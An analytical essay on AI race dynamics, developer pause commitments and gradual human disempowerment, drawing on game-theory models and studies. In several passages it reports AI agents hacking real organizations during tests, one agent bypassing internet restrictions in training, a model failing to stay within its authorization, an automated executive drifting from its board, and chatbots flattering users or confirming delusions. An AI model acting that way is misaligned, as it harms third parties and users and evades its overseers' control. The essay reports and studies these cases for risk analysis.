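With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, which leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, but it would be 0.5 if both took full precautions. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because a team that agreed to full precautions would gain by secretly relaxing them. If enmity fell to 0.5, both teams would choose full safety without any agreement. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

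Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2, which means that capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| **Only its own** | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| **Everyone's** | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

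Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. If µ is 10 and e is 1, for example, the chance of disaster is about 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams. A leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 would accept a 70 per cent risk of disaster. Teams that know nothing about their positions cannot lower their safety in response to a close race.

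Developers should not necessarily keep everything secret. EA Forum's *AI race* points out that secrecy could make it harder for rivals to trust each other, and trust lowers enmity. It adds that leaders who describe AI as a contest with one winner may make cooperation harder by doing so.

The model has one race with one prize, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers release a new AI system every few months, and a developer that is behind can still do harm. The model also leaves out governments, customers and courts, and no team can wait to see what the others do. Its percentages illustrate how the factors interact and are not forecasts.

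### A promise to pause alone

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The commitment was part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks.

Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI, its main reason was that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if it paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's remark to TIME that it made no sense to make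 unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause under this policy if it lacked a significant lead. This resembles the race model's full-information case, in which a leader takes more care the further ahead it is.

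People disagreed about how much had changed. In the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter granted that an earlier description of such commitments had not explicitly promised a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for when other developers did not pause.

Anthropic's argument fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, because a developer that pauses alone loses in either game. The games differ in how much a developer would gain by continuing while its rivals paused. Suppose two developers each get 80 if both pause and 40 if neither does, and a developer that pauses alone gets 20. If the rival pauses with probability q, pausing is worth 20 + 60q on average.

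If a developer that carries on alone gets 100, carrying on is worth 40 + 60q on average, where q is the probability that the rival pauses. That is 20 more than pausing whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If carrying on alone gets it only 60, perhaps because customers and courts would punish it for an accident, carrying on is worth 40 + 20q. Pausing is still worth 20 + 60q, so it is better when q is more than one half, and the game is a stag hunt.

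A developer that refuses to pause alone therefore reveals little about which game it is in. It would reveal more by promising to pause whenever certain rivals did, and by letting outsiders check that it kept its promise.

### Pauses that nobody matched

OpenAI did pause some training alone in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that it was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says it also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

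In September another agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. In response, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorization in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

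These decisions seem to fit neither game. OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and no agreement required it to pause. A developer whose agents attack other companies risks lawsuits, investigations and lost customers whatever its rivals do, so pausing may have been in OpenAI's own interest. The race model allows for this, since the winner suffers from its own disaster and usually takes some precautions. But it predicts too little caution, because each team ignores the harm that its disaster does to others.

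The pauses are weak evidence that developers could sustain longer ones. The first lasted only weeks, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its rivals carried on. Anthropic had paused some of its own riskier training after its models also broke into real organizations during tests, but it launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second incident.

### Attempts to slow down together

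On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a joint approach with three steps in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* reports that OpenAI's Altman pledged to match it and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, however, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and cited Meta's own delay as an example of caution.

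The exchange over evaluators resembles a stag hunt, in which one side moves first and another follows. But it is an easy test, because a company can let evaluators in without slowing down. On the second step, Altman agreed that companies should pace themselves, but neither he nor Musk is reported to have accepted a limit.

OpenAI had already called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. A company in a prisoner's dilemma has good reason to want rules that bind everyone, just as Harbour's owners would have reason to welcome a fine on short breaks. But a large company might also want rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford, so the request alone does not establish OpenAI's motive.

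On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*.

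No Chinese developer signed the accord. The United States and China did agree in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

| Step | Closest game | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's pauses** | Neither | OpenAI's own account | None; OpenAI decides when to resume |
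| **Evaluators inside companies** | Stag hunt, with little at stake | The evaluators themselves | None reported |
| **Industry coordination on pace** | Either, depending on what a company gains by carrying on alone | Evaluators could provide it | None so far |
| **White House accord** | Neither, since it sets no limit on pace | An external auditor | None in law |
| **Talks between the US and China** | Possibly a first step in a stag hunt | An incident channel, which depends on honest reports | None |

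Verification without enforcement is sometimes enough. In the stag hunt version of the example, a developer needs only to believe that its rival is more likely than not to pause, and an evaluator inside the rival's offices could give it that confidence. The prisoner's dilemma version requires a penalty larger than 20, which only a law or an enforceable contract could reliably impose. A private contract might be illegal, since competition law restricts agreements in which rivals limit what they produce.

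What the evaluators disclose also matters. In the race model, information about companies' capabilities can increase the danger. If evaluators announced that two companies were level, each might relax its precautions to get ahead. If they reported only whether each company was keeping to the agreed safeguards, its rivals could check that it was complying without learning how close the race was.

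## AI systems whose influence spreads through institutions

Even if developers agreed to slow down, banks, ministries and hospitals would keep adopting existing AI systems. Such a system can change what an institution does without having any aims of its own. If it does exactly what managers ask, it can carry out a bad measure faster, with fewer people able to object. It can also bring tendencies from its training into many institutions at once, so that they all make the same mistake without anyone planning it.

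### What the software did in the Dutch benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. For more than a decade, until 2019, it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or made them repay money they were entitled to. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The software had a limited part, although people often blame an algorithm. From 2013 the authority used a statistical model that learned from past cases and gave each application a risk score. According to a 2021 Amnesty International report, the highest-scoring applications went to an official, who could not see what had raised the score. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority later judged this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

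Officials, not the model, stopped families' allowances and set the size of their debts. They demanded a whole year's allowance back over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, so some families owed tens of thousands of euros. They were following a strict reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Without needing software, they also investigated whole childminding agencies at once and, in some of these cases, assumed that 80 per cent of the parents were cheating.

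Politicians had demanded tougher checks after gangs from Bulgaria exploited Dutch allowances, and the extra checks had to pay for themselves out of the money they saved or recovered. That money became the fraud teams' proxy, and a euro wrongly reclaimed from an honest family counted as much as a euro from a fraudster. Some people inside the authority knew something was wrong. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser there, wrote that the authority had wronged the parents in one investigation and should compensate them. Managers set her memo aside, and the public learned of it only in 2020.

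The harm could have happened without the model, so the case is weak evidence about what AI does to an institution. It is better evidence about what AI would remove, which is employees who might report a fault. Suppose a more capable system had also read the files, written the demands and answered the parents' letters. If 100 employees each have a 1 per cent chance of reporting a fault, somebody probably will, as in the earlier example. With five employees left, the chance is only about 5 per cent. A developer could train the system to report faults itself, but the managers who ignored their own lawyer would have decided whether to buy it.

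Obedience also has an advantage. When the court adopted a milder reading of the law in 2019, a program could have applied it to every file the next morning, whereas officials have to unlearn old habits.

### The same mistake in many places

The Dutch parents had only one tax authority. A job applicant can usually try another employer, but this helps less if all the employers use the same model. Suppose ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects a fifth of good applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten run the same model on the same CV, the chance is one in five. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so none of them would notice the difference in its own records.

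Institutions that buy AI models from different suppliers may still make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has four possible answers, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to err alike, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others and may fool people too. The study used tests and simulated hiring, so it does not show how often real organizations have made the same mistake.

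A habit can also pass from one company's model to another's through published text. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, defensive character that called itself Sydney. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1 405B, now fall into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but its behaviour could spread without anyone intending it.

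Shared errors matter most where one institution checks another. Suppose a bank, its auditor and its regulator would each miss one bad loan in ten. If they err independently, one bad loan in a thousand gets past all three. If all three rely on the same model's judgement, as many as one in ten could get through.

### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, even if each AI system did what its owner asked and none tried to seize power. They call this gradual disempowerment.

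Their argument starts from why institutions serve people at all. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. They also influence institutions without thinking about it, because institutions depend on them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. To make money, companies have needed human workers and customers.

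| | What it has needed people for | What AI could supply instead |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | Work, and the spending that wages pay for | Labour, and automated firms that buy from one another |
| **State** | Taxes, soldiers, police and officials | Taxes on AI profits, automated weapons, surveillance and offices |
| **Culture** | People to create ideas, pass them on and enjoy them | Songs, news and companionship, and AI systems as an audience |

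Even a dictator needs guards who obey him. An idea that ruins the people who hold it has usually died out with them, which limits how harmful a lasting ideology can be.

Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence. These states live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens, and they tend to be less accountable to them. But Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one, so institutions may outlast the need that helped create them. Being needed also gives people leverage only if they can withhold what others need from them. Slave owners needed their slaves' labor, but slaves had little power to withhold it.

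The next premise is that AI will remove this need. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people could move to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. If AI systems can do both, in nearly every kind of mental work, displaced workers will have few other jobs to move to. This is a forecast, but the argument doesn't require every job to disappear. Suppose a government collects 80 in tax from workers and 20 from AI companies, and is considering a policy that would cut workers' incomes by a tenth and raise AI profits by a fifth. It would lose 8 from workers and gain 4 from AI companies. If the shares were reversed, it would lose 2 and gain 16, so it would have a financial reason to adopt the policy even if its ministers and their principles were the same.

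Competition then rewards those who remove people first. A firm that has staff check every decision is slower than one that doesn't. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but not for software. Students and companies also stop investing in skills they expect AI to make worthless, which makes people less competitive even before AI can do the work. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. In Alexander's terms, the need to satisfy workers, customers and voters would no longer restrain competitors.

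The economy, the state and culture influence one another whether or not this serves people, so a failure in one can spread to the others. People therefore may not be able to rely on one institution to protect them from another. If wages collapse, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. The companies could also spend part of their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

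The outcome could be mild or severe. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while people's share of spending falls from 100 to 5 per cent. People would have five times as much to spend as before but little say in what the economy does, which Kulveit and colleagues would call relative disempowerment. If the price of land also rose a hundredfold, however, they could afford only a twentieth as much land. Disempowerment becomes absolute when the prices of food and energy also rise so much that people can no longer meet their basic needs.

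*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. The Dutch parents lost control of their finances in much the same way, to an office whose software had no goals of its own.

### The production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how the economic part of this might happen. In his story, companies buy software to advise their managers, then let it replace them. Companies that automate less fall behind. Automated firms in building, materials and manufacturing come to trade mostly with one another, forming a network Critch calls the production web, and they trade too fast for regulators to follow.

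Workers get generous retirement packages and everyone gets very cheap goods, so nobody can persuade a court that the companies have done any harm. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving them, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies keep producing until they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

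Critch tells the story several ways. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate to keep up, governments demand detailed reports, and the companies move to countries with looser rules. Every version ends the same way because competition keeps replacing slow producers with faster ones, no matter who automates first.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others carry on and that person catches up, so the process is robust. It is agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may be easier than persuading one person to leave the group. Critch chooses not to call such a process an agent, which is consistent with coordination traps failing the tests of agency discussed earlier.

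If he is right, making one company's AI safer, or shutting it down, would not be enough, because other companies would take its place. He recommends both reducing the competitive pressure and giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside. He also thinks some of these processes are good, and endorses a proposal for regulators to compete to find ways to control AI.

But the three endings are not independent evidence that Critch's process is robust, because he wrote all three stories that way. One reader objected that the stories assume companies always make the most efficient change, whereas large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers may oppose automation. Mowshowitz similarly argues that few real markets are perfectly competitive.

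### Whether aligned companies would still serve their owners

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, argued that competition may explain why the companies produce and reinvest so much, but not why their shareholders never get to spend the proceeds. If an automated chief executive served the shareholders, it would tell the board where things were heading and try to help. Christiano concluded that the AI systems in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, meaning that they don't do what their own users want.

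Christiano also thought that companies could look after people without becoming much less competitive. In one of his examples, one owner reinvests 95 per cent of their income while most others reinvest 99 per cent. He estimated that this owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the share falls by only about 31 per cent.

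Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagined an automated chief executive that regularly checks its decisions with the board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The program warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Like the bus companies that cut their drivers' breaks, the boards all wish the others would stop, but they cannot reach an agreement. Critch added that tiny departures could add up to a complete loss of alignment, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That is true only if the departures compound and nobody corrects them.

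Christiano answered that a program which keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. The two men therefore disagreed partly about what the word "misalignment" means. Their more important disagreement was about how much a company loses by keeping people involved. If a company that keeps its meetings grows by 9 per cent a year and its rivals grow by 10, it takes about 76 years to shrink to half its size relative to theirs. If the meetings hold its growth to 5 per cent, it takes about 15 years. Nobody yet has good figures for how much keeping people involved slows a company's growth.

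Carl Shulman, who also took part in the discussion, thought that governments would step in. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced about two-fifths of the world's output and had an even larger share of the AI and computing industries. He noted that governments have regulated companies over much smaller dangers than human extinction, and have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. He also expected honest AI advisers to warn leaders in time. Critch expected the change to be too gradual to bring the leaders together. He put the chance of extinction through such a race between cultures this century at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3 per cent. By 2024, he put the chance that people would gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result at 50 per cent. These are personal judgements and can't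 be calculated from the stories.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

If people are handing over judgement to AI, their conversations with it may already contain signs of this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. When they wrote the paper, Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their two co-authors had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

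They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that his beliefs about reality are inaccurate, his value judgements are not authentically his own, or his actions do not fit his values. Someone's real values are seldom clear from a chat log, so they mainly rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment, from none to severe. They also looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written.

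| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Severe cases | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distorted beliefs** | The model confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| **Distorted value judgements** | The user trusts only the model's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| **Distorted actions** | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

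These percentages are small, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with a severe potential to distort beliefs. The count of actual cases is probably too low, since someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot. The ratings came from another Claude model, which was within one level of a human rater more than 95 per cent of the time, although that is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale.

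About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the rise came from changes in the models, in the users or in the kinds of people who leave ratings.

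Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The same was true where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but not where there were signs, often including regret, that their actions or value judgements had been distorted. Training on such ratings could therefore encourage the behaviour, as it may have done in the update that made GPT-4o more flattering. A reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers did only slightly better. When Sharma and colleagues used it to choose among up to 32 answers to prompts that invited disempowering replies, the share of such replies hardly changed.

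We can learn little about institutions from these results, because each log covers one conversation with one person. A log cannot show whether a ministry now routinely follows a model's advice, or whether it has dismissed the people who used to question such advice. The study also deliberately leaves out much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. It does not count losing a skill as disempowerment if the person can still see the world accurately and act on their values. Software development made up about 40 per cent of the conversations and looked almost harmless, yet a programmer who happily hands over all their work may be helping to make programmers unnecessary.

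Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will probably compete with other people who use AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If the people using AI work faster but their output no longer reflects their own values, the values expressed in important work could shift even while humans still hold the jobs. Testing this would require organizations' internal records of how often staff overrule a model, what happens to them when they do, and whether complaints lead to changes.

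### Resistance that the scenarios leave out

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), he calls these scenarios technologically deterministic because in them technology develops and society merely adjusts. He objects that in Kulveit and colleagues' account, feedback only makes the danger worse, whereas a full account would also include feedback that slows it down.

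Such feedback can arise because people react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that makes it fail, and fear of losing jobs to AI could likewise produce a political movement before many jobs are lost. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to organize, because many are highly skilled. He imagines open conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that expectations of advanced AI could cause before such AI exists.

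He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. Early choices can be hard to undo, as when Britain set the width of its railway tracks by law in 1846. The European Union has stricter rules on AI and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while China's government tightly controls both companies and public debate. He therefore expects different outcomes in different places, whereas Kulveit and colleagues warn of a global and permanent loss of influence.

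The criticism weakens the prediction of a smooth decline more than it weakens the warning. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance also needs leverage. Hollywood's writers were able to win limits on the use of AI after a long strike in 2023 because the studios still needed them. Workers whose labor nobody needs would have no such leverage. Kulveit and colleagues do consider what happens if some countries hold back. The countries that don't might become the most powerful, so the largest economies could be the ones where people have the least say.

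### Keeping human leverage

Kulveit and colleagues offer several proposals but admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" to stop the process. They would begin by measuring the process. Governments could track AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and estimate how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. These figures would be useful as long as little depended on them. If a law required people to make 80 per cent of a company's decisions, the company could comply by hiring someone to sign whatever the software recommended.

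Rules that require human oversight have the same weakness. An official who must approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. Chin and colleagues argue that control requires working means to observe, decide and intervene, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The Dutch officials who reviewed high-risk applications had the power to intervene, but they saw a score without the reasons for it. A useful rule would give the reviewer the reasons, enough time and the authority to refuse, and would protect her from dismissal for refusing. All of this would slow the institution down, so its managers will be tempted to evade the rule.

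Taxes on AI profits could fund payments to replace lost wages, but they would not replace the leverage people had when their labor was needed. A government could cut the payments in its next budget. Shares in AI companies would be somewhat safer, since taking them away means seizing property, but owning them would not guarantee lasting power either. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

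Institutions that check one another could use different models and have people review a random sample of cases without seeing any model's answer. Using different models may not be enough, because the best models often make the same mistakes. The reviews would catch some of these shared errors and keep a few people in practice. They would cost far less than having people review every case, so institutions would face less competitive pressure to drop them.

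Limits on how far AI may replace people are harder to sustain. The more a limit reduces profits, the more a company gains by evading it and the more a country gains by not adopting it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard such limits mostly as stopgaps that need international agreement. The Montreal Protocol shows that a treaty can make staying out costly, but its signatories gave up only a few replaceable chemicals, while countries that limited AI would give up part of its main economic benefit.

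Another proposal is to give people AI delegates that argue for their interests and keep pace with automated companies and offices. A parent who received an unfair demand from a tax authority could have a delegate read the law, find the error and appeal the same day. This would help against an institution that uses AI to wear people down. But the delegates would need to be loyal to the people they represented. If most ran on the same model, they could also all overlook the same error.
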